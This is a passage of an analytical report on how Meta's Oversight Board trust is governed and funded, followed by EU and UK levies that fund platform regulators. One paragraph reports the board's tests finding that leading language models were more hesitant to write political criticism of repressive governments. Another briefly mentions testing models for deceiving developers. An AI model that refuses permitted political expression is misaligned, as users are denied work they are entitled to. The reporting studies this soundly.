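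Some of these vetoes are still defensible. Without beneficiaries to object, trustees might rewrite the trust's purpose to suit themselves, and a settlor's veto prevents that. A veto also doesn't let Meta change anything alone, because the trustees must want an amendment and consider it necessary or advisable for carrying out the trust's purpose.

Clause 5.6 allows Meta to transfer its powers, including the vetoes, to any person or organisation, such as a foundation or a retired judge, or to give them up permanently. Because Meta could later withdraw a transfer, only a permanent release would bind it.

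Section 3 also lets Meta demand any or all of the trust's assets at any time, without anyone's approval, in exchange for other property of equal value. The stated reason for this power is tax. It makes Meta the owner of the assets for federal income tax purposes, so Meta, not the trust, pays the tax on investment income. Meta has also waived any right to reimbursement from the trust.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can dismiss them

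Meta appoints all the individual trustees (clause 6.2.1). It cannot choose a sitting board member, and it must fill vacancies if fewer than three trustees remain.

Meta also names the trustees' chair (clause 6.2.2). The 2019 agreement did not provide for a chair, but Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) included this power. The trustees decide most matters by majority vote, and the chair's vote settles a tie. There were six trustees in June 2025, so they could split three to three, and Meta's choice of chair could then decide the outcome.

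Meta's power to dismiss trustees matters more. Trustees serve an initial term of two years and then terms of three years. Under clause 6.2.3, Meta can direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term. It can also do so during a window at the start of every term after the first. The published text gives the length of this window as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because someone replaced "six" with "twelve" without deleting the old figures, probably in the December 2025 amendment. Twelve is the more likely reading, though only a clean copy of the June 2025 text could confirm the change.

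If twelve is correct, Meta can dismiss a trustee at will during half of each three-year term. No trustee is ever more than 18 months from the next time Meta can do this, so Meta could replace all of them within 18 months. Meta's power to dismiss trustees was much narrower in 2019, and had grown by the time the trustees signed the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023).

| | October 2019 | August 2023 | December 2025 |
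|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a trustee's terms | Five years, except a first term of one year for the first appointee | Two years, then three | Two years, then three |
| Share of each later term in which Meta can dismiss without cause | 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 50 per cent, or 33 per cent if the new window is six months |
| Number of individual trustees | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 | 3 to 6 |
| Who names the chair | No chair | Meta | Meta |
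| Who must agree to an amendment | Individual trustees, corporate trustee and Facebook | Individual trustees, corporate trustee and Meta | Individual trustees and Meta, plus the corporate trustee if its duties increase |

Some changes have limited Meta's power. Under the 2023 text, it could have added five trustees to the six already serving, but the new limit of six prevents this when every seat is full. Meta also now needs a majority of the trustees to agree before it can remove the chair from that role, although it no longer has to show that the chair broke the rules.

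Outside the windows, Meta can remove a trustee whom anyone has formally accused of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain crimes in a complaint to law enforcement (clause 6.2.7, in place since 2019). The complaint can come from any country and does not have to lead to a charge. A board that rules on political speech makes many enemies, and one of them could easily file such a complaint against a trustee. Meta could then choose whether to remove the trustee.

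Trustees who want another term therefore face the same pressure as a director waiting for a grant to be renewed, because both know who will decide and roughly when. However, the trustees do not rule on posts, so Meta would have to influence the board through them. That would be slower and harder to hide than if Meta could dismiss board members itself.

### What protects the board

The trustees' control of spending is probably the board's best protection. As managers of the LLC, they can direct the corporate trustee to pay for the purposes set out in the LLC's agreement. For any other purpose, they decide as trustees whether to release the money. They don't need Meta's consent for either, so Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by blocking the next month's salaries.

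Meta can still see how quickly the money is going. Clause 6.11.1 entitles it to monthly accounts, partly because it is a public company with reporting duties. The 2019 version covered both the trust and the LLC, but the current one covers only the trust, so Meta should learn less about how the board spends its money. The public has no right to any accounts, though the corporate trustee may publish them once Meta has accepted them.

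Clause 6.8.4 also makes the trustees fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to put the trust's purpose before their own interests. Clause 2.2 describes protecting the board's independent judgement as a vital part of their role. These duties are hard to enforce, because a trustee is liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, proved by clear and convincing evidence. But the same limits on liability mean that trustees who fund work Meta dislikes have little reason to fear a lawsuit over an honest decision.

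Individual board members have less protection than it first appears. Under clause 4.8.2(d), the LLC's managers need the consent of the individual trustees to end a member's contract or decline to renew it, but the managers and the trustees are the same people. In the original structure, as Thomas and colleagues describe it, members had three-year contracts, renewable twice, and the managers could remove someone who had not performed satisfactorily.

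The trust agreement does not expressly forbid the trustees from removing a member because of a decision. A ban in the charter or bylaws would help, but it would have less legal force than one in the trust agreement. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the trust agreement takes precedence if the governing documents conflict, followed by the LLC agreement, the charter and the bylaws. Under clause 2.6 of the trust agreement, the trustees are also to treat the charter and bylaws as guidelines. A trustee who removed a member for an unpopular ruling would violate the spirit of clause 2.2, but the member might struggle to prove it.

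### If Meta wanted its money back

Clause 1.4 rules out a refund to Meta, and section 8 would send any leftover money elsewhere. To get its money back, Meta would have to find a way around both.

Meta could try to amend the trust's terms. Suppose it replaced the trustees over 18 months with people willing to return the money. The new trustees would still have to claim that returning it helped carry out the trust's purpose, which would be very hard to defend in court. The greater danger is that nobody would sue, because users have no standing as beneficiaries and the dismissed trustees would no longer be in office.

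Transferring the money to another trust might be easier to justify. Clause 4.14 allows this if Meta and the trustees agree and the other trust has "the same or similar" purpose. The agreement doesn't define "similar", and its protections would normally stop covering the money after the transfer. The new trust could give Meta more control, even if Meta couldn't take the money back for its own use.

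Meta could also exploit its power to swap assets by demanding the trust's cash in exchange for an office building of equal value. The trustees would judge whether the values matched and could pay for an independent appraisal. But the corporate trustee needs Meta's consent to sell property, so the board might own a valuable building and be unable to pay its staff. The trustees could argue that a building they cannot freely sell is worth less than its market price. Such a swap would be an extraordinary use of a tax provision, and a court might well stop it. Meta could remove the risk by giving up the power on 30 days' notice, but it would lose the tax treatment the power was meant to secure.

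### If Meta stopped giving

The trust gives the board time but no lasting security, because Meta could stop providing money without breaking any clause, dismissing any trustee or explaining itself. The board would continue on the money it already had, and the trustees could make that last longer by cutting staff or taking fewer cases.

*Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta will add an undisclosed sum to fund the board through 2028. This gives the trustees money for longer, but everyone involved also knows when Meta must next decide whether to keep paying.

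The trustees could look for other donors, although the agreement makes this difficult. Only a "U.S. Person", a category in American tax law, may contribute, which would exclude a direct gift from a European foundation. Clause 2.1 also commits any donor with its own online platform to an intention to follow the board's decisions on individual pieces of content. This condition might deter a rival social media company from contributing.

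A new donor would not gain any of Meta's powers, because the definition of "settlor" excludes all other contributors. If a foundation paid the board's entire budget for ten years, the board would no longer depend on Meta for money, but Meta would still appoint the trustees and hold the vetoes. Meta would also keep these powers if it gave the board an endowment large enough for its investment returns to fund the board.

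### If the board wanted to advise an AI company

The original trust could not have paid for this, because its purpose covered only content on Facebook and Instagram. Since 2023 its purpose has covered independent decisions, review and policy advice about "content governance on one or more online platforms".

Some work for an AI company could fit this description. For example, the board might advise on which political images a chatbot should refuse to create, if the chatbot counted as an online platform. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it deceived its developers, would almost certainly not fit, because content governance is about what people may see and post, not what a model can do or how it behaves.

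Even advice on chatbot content could require Meta's approval. Clause 2.1 describes the existing board's task as reviewing content and advising on Meta's policies. Extending that task to another company might require changing the charter, which takes the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The trustees could instead create a separate company for the new work, but Meta would have to consent to that too. If the work went beyond content governance, the trustees would need to amend the trust's purpose, which also requires Meta's permission.

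Meta develops AI models itself, so it would be deciding whether a body it funds could work for a competitor. It might agree, since a wider role could bring the board other sources of income and make it more credible. It could also refuse for commercial reasons without having to disclose them.

An AI company that wanted this kind of oversight would probably do better to create its own trust. Delaware law would let it include model testing in the trust's purpose from the start. It could also fix the trustees' terms and let someone else appoint their successors, but it would have to give up those powers before it knew what the overseer would find.

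## What happened to the Oversight Board under its trust?

Meta has kept the Oversight Board running since 2020, but its recent contributions have been much smaller than its early ones, and in 2026 it told board members that it might stop paying after 2028. The board criticised Meta in public throughout. There is no public sign that Meta tried to recover money already in the trust. It had easier ways to pressure the board, because it decides how much more to pay, when to pay, and whether the board may work for anyone else.

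### From $130 million to $13 million

Facebook made its first large commitment, $130 million, in December 2019. Harris wrote for the company in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that this should last about six years, which works out to roughly $22 million a year. Facebook intended to keep paying after that, and would use reports from the board and the trust to assess how much more they needed.

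In 2022, before six years had passed, the Oversight Board announced that Meta would contribute another $150 million. The board had issued only 25 rulings by then.

Sources disagree about the size of the next commitment, in 2024. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* put it at $35 million or more a year for three years, while Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) put it at $30 million or more a year for the same length of time. Both cited a blog post by the board. But in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chair of the trust, Stephen Neal, described a contribution of $30 million that would fund the board through 2027. Meta may therefore have promised about $30 million, $90 million or $105 million in total.

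One possible explanation is that Meta added $30 million and the trust planned to spend at least that much each year, partly from money it already held. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, from April 2026, gives this some support. It put Meta's total payments at more than $280 million, the sum of the first two commitments. Two annual payments of $30 million would have brought the total to $340 million. But Engadget may have just added up the earlier announcements.

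| Date | Meta's commitment | Period the money should cover |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
| 2022 | $150 million | No stated end date |
| 2024 | $30 million in total, or at least $30 million to $35 million a year | Through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

The board also cut staff in 2024. Neal called these "targeted cuts" and said the board was "fully confident" that Meta would provide more money, according to Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers*. Social Media Today expected the cuts to reduce the number of cases the board could hear. Outsiders can learn little from Neal's confidence, because the chair of a trust with one major donor has good reason to sound confident while that donor decides whether to give more.

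The larger threat became public in April 2026, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had reduced the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might pay nothing after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Platformer's sources blamed changing priorities and pressure on budgets, while Meta was looking for savings to help pay for AI infrastructure. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*, drawing on the same reporting, added that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, but that it was unclear what the board would have to change to get more money.

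Meta replied that it had already committed to fund the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed", Engadget reported. Six weeks later, on 28 May, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced more money for the same period in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. He did not give the amount, which Reuters reported as $13 million. It is hard to see why the board needed more money in May if Meta had fully funded it through 2028 in April.

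If the board spent $30 million a year, Meta's $13 million top-up would last about five months. Unless the trust has large reserves, the board will have to keep shrinking to reach the end of 2028. TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) pointed out that the top-up does not necessarily change Meta's plans after 2028. Neither Meta nor the board has announced any money for 2029.

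### Criticism before and after the top-up

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policy changes, but did not consult it on these. Critics asked what the board was for if Meta made such decisions alone, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported.

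The board responded that April with its first rulings since the changes. According to Reuters, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights, and made 17 recommendations. The board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs. Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up and did not mention the others.

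At that time the board believed it had money through 2027, and Carozza saw no sign that Meta had soured on it. The April rebuke therefore shows what the board would publish when it felt fairly secure. Its conduct in 2026, when its future was in doubt, is a harder test:

- In March, about a month before Platformer's report, the board warned that Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, were no proper substitute for fact-checking and could endanger human rights if Meta expanded them globally.
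- On 4 June, a week after the top-up, it raised concerns about due process in Meta's account bans, according to Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.
- In September it called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reported. The co-chairs also responded publicly when Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries (Oversight Board, 2026).
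- On 20 October the co-chairs accused Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" during elections.

The October statement concerned two politically sensitive mistakes. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to President Trump, shortly before the midterm elections. It had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The Oversight Board (2026) asked why No Kings was not in the programme that gives important accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026).

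The March warning counts against the idea that doubts about funding silenced the board. The June criticism is harder to interpret, because the board might have held it back until its funding was secure. But the board had taken up Meta's account bans in the second half of 2025, and it may just have finished in early June.

### How often does Meta lose, and how often does it comply?

The annual report for 2024 does not give the number of rulings that went against Meta. A simple overturn rate would be misleading anyway, because Meta had already conceded in nearly half of that year's decisions. Of the 65 decisions the board issued, 31 were summary decisions. These cover cases in which Meta changed its mind after the board had selected the case, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

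The board also chooses its own cases. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued about one decision for every 8,600 of them. If it picks cases that Meta probably got wrong, it will overturn Meta often, whatever its attitude to the company.

The binding rulings apply to individual posts. Wider changes depend on recommendations, which Meta must answer within 60 days but need not follow. In the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, published for its fifth anniversary in December 2025, the board said Meta had implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report from earlier that year gave a similar figure, 74 per cent, but this included recommendations still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did. The board's detailed count is much less flattering:

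| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in part | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility assessment | 46 | 15% |
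| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a still higher headline figure, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but this counts recommendations that Meta agreed only to explore as well as those it agreed to implement. In the appendix to its report on the board for the second half of 2025, Meta listed only 21 of 89 recommendations as complete. It classed another 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and had no further updates on the other two.

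Both Meta and the board can use the word "implemented" loosely. After Brazil's 2022 election, for example, the board asked Meta to create a framework for measuring how well it protects elections, and to report the results publicly. Meta said in June 2025 that it had done so. The board had not yet seen the framework in use when it published its anniversary report, and in October 2026 it complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing whether its election work succeeded.

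All of these figures give a small change to a notification the same weight as a change to the rules on hate speech. They also leave out what Meta does without asking the board, including the changes it made in January 2025. And a board can raise its success rate by asking for less, which would make it less independent.

### Pressures that bypass the trust

Meta can limit the board's work by referring fewer questions to it. In April 2025 Carozza told Reuters that referrals were steady, but a year later Platformer's sources said they had slowed. When Carozza announced the top-up, Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. None of these statements included figures.

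If Meta referred less to the board, the board would still have cases, since Meta referred only eight in 2024 and users supplied the rest. It would lose more from receiving fewer policy questions, which give it a chance to influence a rule before Meta adopts it. The board also relies on Meta to answer questions about each case and to supply evidence of what its recommendations achieved. In its anniversary report, the board admitted that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

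Paying in instalments gives Meta another way to put pressure on the board. According to Engadget's source, by April 2026 Meta had paid the trust only half of its contribution for 2028, which was already smaller than earlier ones, while it discussed the board's future. Meta could still use the unpaid half to bargain. Instalments probably also explain how Meta could cut funding in 2026, only months after the board said its operations were fully funded up to 2027.

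These pressures now fall more directly on the board's co-chairs. Neal wrote in the annual report that they had joined the managers of the company that employs the board's staff, to bring strategy, budget and operations together. This gives the co-chairs more say over spending, but they must now plan around Meta's next payment while also speaking for the board when it criticises Meta.

### The attempt to work with AI companies

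Meta has long encouraged the board to find other sources of money, but the board needs Meta's consent to work for AI companies. Engadget reported that the two began discussing this in the autumn of 2025, and that by April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would agree.

Some AI companies had privately told the board they were open to the idea, according to Engadget's source, though none had shown interest publicly. In December 2025 Carozza described the discussions as "really preliminary". The AI companies' hesitation may therefore have contributed as much as Meta to the lack of a deal.

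Meta has legitimate reasons to be careful. Its officials have briefed board members on confidential details of its moderation systems, and it would want to know how the board would protect these while advising a competitor. A confidentiality agreement could address that concern, but not Meta's commercial reasons to refuse. The board also lost an ally inside the company when Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, left in 2025.

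Meanwhile, the board has found work that does not need an AI company as a client. In July 2026 it published tests of ten language models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Researchers asked the models for protest flyers, poems and other political criticism of governments and leaders in ten countries. Gil (2026) reported in *Meta’s Oversight Board Finds Top AI Models Are Hesitant* that the models were less willing to criticise governments and leaders known for restricting political speech. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) saw the project as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta.

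Such studies can make the board better known among AI companies, but they do not replace Meta's money. They also create a conflict of interest, because the board depends on Meta while publishing assessments of Meta's competitors. In October the board appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### Appeals Centre Europe

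Meta was more accommodating when the trust wanted to fund a new organisation in Europe, and readily agreed to amend the governing documents. The organisation, Appeals Centre Europe, began in 2024 with a grant from the trust, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. It settles disputes between social media platforms and their users under the European Union's Digital Services Act. RTÉ (2025) reported that, after the initial grant, the centre planned to fund itself from fees that platforms pay for each case, and that users pay nothing.

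The platform pays these fees but, unlike a bond issuer, does not choose its overseer, because a user decides whether to bring the dispute. Any bias the fees create may well favour users, because a centre known for ruling against platforms should attract more disputes and earn more.

The centre often rules against platforms. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, shows that the centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 decisions for which it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Adding these would raise the share of decisions against platforms to 88 per cent, but a default does not show whether the platform was wrong. The widely repeated figure of more than three-quarters, from the Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency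 Report* (2025), has the same problem because it also includes defaults.

Even the 59 per cent is not an error rate for social media as a whole, because people bring disputes when they think a platform is wrong. Three groups that campaign against hate speech and other online harms also accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases.

Among the disputes about posts that it reviewed, the centre ruled against Facebook and Instagram 61 per cent of the time, and against TikTok and YouTube 59 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the mix of cases differs between platforms, but it shows no sign that the grant led the centre to favour Meta.

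Case fees have not secured the platforms' cooperation. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube at first supplied nothing and blamed inadequate privacy safeguards at the centre. The two have since agreed on how to share data. The centre's decisions are also not binding. It issued more than 1,000 to the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

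### Is the board captive?

Critics of the board start from its lack of legal authority. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes it as a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator", whose rulings technically bind no one. The board calls its rulings binding under Meta's charter for it. These descriptions can both be true because Meta promised to follow the rulings and has so far done so, although no state requires it to.

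Other critics think the board is too slow and too small to matter. It has published a little over 200 decisions in more than five years, and some took months. Meta's $280 million works out to about $1.4 million per decision. This figure is crude because the money also paid for policy work and the European grant, and some of it may be unspent. Still, it helps explain why a company looking for savings would question the cost.

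In its defence, the board points to its own leadership, fixed terms for members, and a trust from which Meta cannot withdraw money over a ruling it dislikes. It also argues that no other outside body can question Meta and get answers in the same way, and that no other platform has accepted similar scrutiny. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called the board an industry-leading model of independent oversight. That praise could be a sign of the board's independence or of its usefulness to Meta, since a company benefits from a respected critic whose criticism does it little harm.

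The Oversight Board has criticized Meta's new hate speech policy, its deepfake rules and its conduct during two elections. That is enough to reject the critics' simplest claim, that the board publishes only what Meta wants. But much of this criticism came in statements and recommendations that Meta could ignore. It is weaker evidence of independence than an order forcing Meta to act against its interests would be, and the board can issue binding orders only about individual posts.

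The record also does not show that Meta cut the board's funding in retaliation. The cuts came about a year after the board's harshest criticism, but also while Meta was reducing human moderation and looking for savings. The motive may make little difference to the board's staff, who learned either way that money they had counted on could be cut.

Nobody can observe what the board would have published with a guaranteed income. It might have chosen different cases, used blunter language or asked for changes that it left out because it assumed Meta would refuse, and a list of rulings would not show any of this. Comparing 2025 with 2026 does not isolate the effect of funding, because Meta's policies changed along with its funding of the board. A better test would compare early drafts with the published versions, and the dates the board finished its reports with the dates Meta made funding decisions,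 but an outside researcher would need the board's internal records.

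## Do compulsory levies and fees make a regulator dependent on its industry?

Meta can choose whether to give more money to its Oversight Board's trust, but it must pay the fee that the European Commission, the European Union's executive, charges for supervising Facebook and Instagram. With a levy like this, legislators and officials, rather than companies, decide whether the funding continues. Companies keep some influence because they can sue over the amount or, as American drug makers do, negotiate what the regulator will deliver in return. Evidence from drug review suggests that the deadlines agreed in those negotiations have affected safety more than the source of the money has.

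### How to design a levy

Legislators have to decide who is liable, usually by setting a size threshold so that small companies pay nothing. They also need a base, which determines how much each liable company owes:

- Revenue is fairly easy to check and reaches companies that lose money, but a charge on it is harder on businesses with thin margins.
- Profit reflects ability to pay. But a company that spends everything it earns on growth would owe nothing, however much work it made for the regulator.
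- User numbers reflect a service's reach. They miss the risks from a model that a developer uses only inside the company.
- The computing power used to train a model gives a rough idea of how capable it is, but officials would have to rely largely on developers' own records. One American proposal would instead charge the companies that supply the computing power.

The law can set a levy at a fixed rate, such as 0.1 per cent of revenue, or let the regulator recover its costs. A fixed rate brings in more money as the industry grows, which gives the regulator a reason to want growth. Under cost recovery, the regulator sets its budget first and divides the bill among the companies. If one company leaves, the others pay more and the regulator's income stays the same. Fee-funded American bank supervisors, by contrast, lose income when a bank changes its charter and moves to another supervisor.

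| | Who is liable | What decides each company's share | Who sets the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform fee | Providers of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Users, and the part of the year under supervision | The Commission, from its estimated costs |
| Ofcom's online safety fee (UK) | Providers with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue, unless exempt | Revenue | Ofcom, from its costs |
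| New York's charge on AI developers | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | "Pro rata", with no stated base | The state's Department of Financial Services, from its costs |
| US drug-review fee | Companies that apply to sell a new drug or already sell certain approved ones | Number of applications and products | Congress, by a formula that follows talks between the regulator and industry |

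### The European Union's formula

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) contains the detailed method, which has five steps:

1. By 30 June each year, the Commission publishes an estimate of what supervision will cost in the following year. It adds any deficit from an earlier year or subtracts any surplus.
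2. It gives each service a coefficient, U, that depends on monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users gets 1, and each further 10 million users adds 0.2.
3. It multiplies U by T, the fraction of the year for which the service was subject to the DSA's strictest rules.
4. It divides the estimated cost among the services in proportion to the results. A service's share is therefore the total cost × (U × T) ÷ the sum of U × T for all services.
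5. It caps each provider's bill at 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income, measured as the whole corporate group's profit in the previous financial year. The providers below their caps then cover whatever the capped ones do not pay.

Companies see a provisional bill by the end of September and have two weeks to comment. The Commission decides by the end of November, and payment is due by 31 December. A company can't avoid paying by hiding its accounts, because the Commission then assumes that the cap does not apply. Late payers owe interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's rate.

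OpenAI will soon come under this system. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which will bring stricter duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI becomes liable for the fee when those duties begin, so it should owe almost nothing for 2026 and get its first substantial bill in late 2027, if it makes enough profit to owe anything.

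*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, which means a coefficient of 3.2. All other figures in the following example are invented. Suppose the Commission needs €50 million, every service has been under supervision all year, and the coefficients add up to 100. Each unit of the coefficient then costs €500,000.

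| Provider | Coefficient | Share before the cap | Group profit | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.2 | €1.6m | None | €0 | €0 |
| Company A | 10 | €5.0m | €2bn | €1m | €1.0m |
| Company B | 40 | €20.0m | €80bn | €40m | €22.6m |
| All others | 46.8 | €23.4m | Too high for the cap to matter | Not reached | €26.4m |
| Total | 100 | €50.0m | | | €50.0m |

OpenAI and company A together leave €5.6 million unpaid. Company B and the others split this amount according to their coefficients, which adds about 13 per cent to their bills. OpenAI would owe its full share only if its profit reached €3.2 billion.

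The Commission collects €50 million whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, so it has no financial reason to treat the company leniently. It also raises no extra money by bringing more services under the rules, because an additional payer only reduces what the others owe.

The system depends on some payers being very profitable, because the caps limit what the Commission can collect to 0.05 per cent of the providers' combined profits. Large platforms earn enough that this limit doesn't matter, but a levy with the same cap that covered only AI developers might raise very little while most of them were losing money.

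### Some large companies paid little or nothing

The profit cap strongly affected how the fees were divided in the first year. Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported the Commission's preliminary figures, under which Alphabet and Meta would together pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total, or 69 per cent. Amazon would pay nothing despite revenue of $514 billion in 2022, because the cap depends on profit. X would also pay nothing, and Snap confirmed that it would not pay either.

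Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reported that Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that a loss-making company could have more users, or cause the regulator more work, and still pay nothing. They have a point about fairness. X had been arguing publicly with the Commission for months when it received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025, after an investigation that its competitors had probably helped pay for.

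However, a fee can be unfair between companies without making the regulator dependent on them. Alphabet and Meta supplied most of the money in 2023 but could not withhold it, and the amounts are small for companies of their size. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Under the cap, any group with a profit of at least €22 billion could owe that much.

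### What Meta and TikTok won in court

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, and both won on 10 September 2025, though their victories were limited. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) covers both judgments.

TikTok objected to how the Commission had counted its users. The Commission had bought data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service, rather than relying on the companies' own figures, which used different methods and were sometimes confidential. The General Court accepted this approach in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, so it was reasonable to measure them all the same way.

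The Commission had attached the method to each company's individual fee decision, which it can adopt with little outside scrutiny. The judges held that such an important part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a set of general rules that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The judgment therefore makes it harder for the Commission to change the method by itself, which protects companies from arbitrary bills but also gives politicians another chance to interfere with the regulator's income.

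TikTok did not get its money back. The judges annulled the decision but kept it in force until the Commission replaced it, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. They reasoned that TikTok still owed a fee for 2023, and that immediate refunds to TikTok and other companies could leave the Commission without the means to do its job. Keeping the decision in force may be the most useful part of the ruling for anyone designing a levy, because a regulator that had to repay its budget whenever it lost on a technicality would be very wary of the companies most likely to sue.

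The judges did not rule on TikTok's objections to the use of group-wide profits, to the way other companies cover a capped provider's share, or to the staff costs in the total. Those issues could affect the size of the fees far more than the choice of legal document.

The Commission appealed both judgments. It filed its appeal in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. While an appeal is pending, the judgment is not final and the 12 months do not start.

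Companies have kept suing over the fees. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven cases pending in March 2026, including the two appeals. Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in challenging one or more years' fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies in the latest cases dispute the use of group-wide profits as well as the user figures. Every company charged in 2025 still paid by the deadline.

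### More money than the Commission could use

The fee has given the European Commission more money than it could spend. The Commission reported that it charged companies for an estimated €58.2 million of supervision in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million. More than a quarter of the money was left over, mainly because the Commission hired staff later than planned and spent less on IT. The fee paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff that year.

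The companies benefit from the surplus later. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) puts the cost of supervision in 2027 at €58.5 million, with the equivalent of 270 full-time staff. After subtracting the surplus from 2025, the Commission will charge €42.9 million in 2026. The drop from the €54.8 million it charged in 2025 could be mistaken for a budget cut.

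The lawsuits did not obviously make the Commission timid. During 2025 it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings, sent companies seven sets of preliminary findings and fined X. It might have done more if no one had sued or if it had filled its vacancies sooner, but a lack of fee income did not hold it back.

### Ofcom charges a share of revenue

Britain has chosen a different base. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and Parliament wanted the companies under the Act to cover the cost. The fees must cover Ofcom's annual online safety costs but not exceed them, according to the UK government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act*. The part of the Act on charges, *Duties of providers of regulated services*, also requires Ofcom to make the link between its costs and its fees transparent.

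A provider must pay fees under the UK Online Safety Act if its qualifying worldwide revenue, roughly what it earns from the services the Act covers, is at least £250 million. Providers with less than £10 million of relevant UK revenue are exempt, according to MLex's *Platforms have final say in UK Online Safety Act fees* (2025). Ofcom recommended the £250 million threshold, but the decision was the technology secretary's. Kendall, who held that post, agreed to it in a letter to Ofcom's chief executive, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025).

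Ofcom's early estimate of the rate was about 0.02 per cent of qualifying revenue, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime fees and penalties consultation*. That would cost a company at the threshold about £50,000 a year. A company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue and no profit would owe about £2 million, while the EU would charge it nothing. Britain's system therefore addresses Meta and ByteDance's complaint about loss-making rivals, but it also charges companies that may be short of cash.

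The first charging year runs from April 2026 to March 2027. Companies had until 11 April 2026 to report their revenue and could expect invoices by September, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). For 2027/28, Ofcom plans to publish its rates in March and start sending invoices in April, according to its *Online safety fees*.

The first year's fees depend on revenue from 2024, and the following year's on revenue from 2025. This delay hardly matters for a mature company, but an AI developer can grow from almost nothing to billions in revenue within two years. Under similar rules, it could create more work for the regulator than most other companies well before it owed its first fee.

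### New York will charge frontier developers

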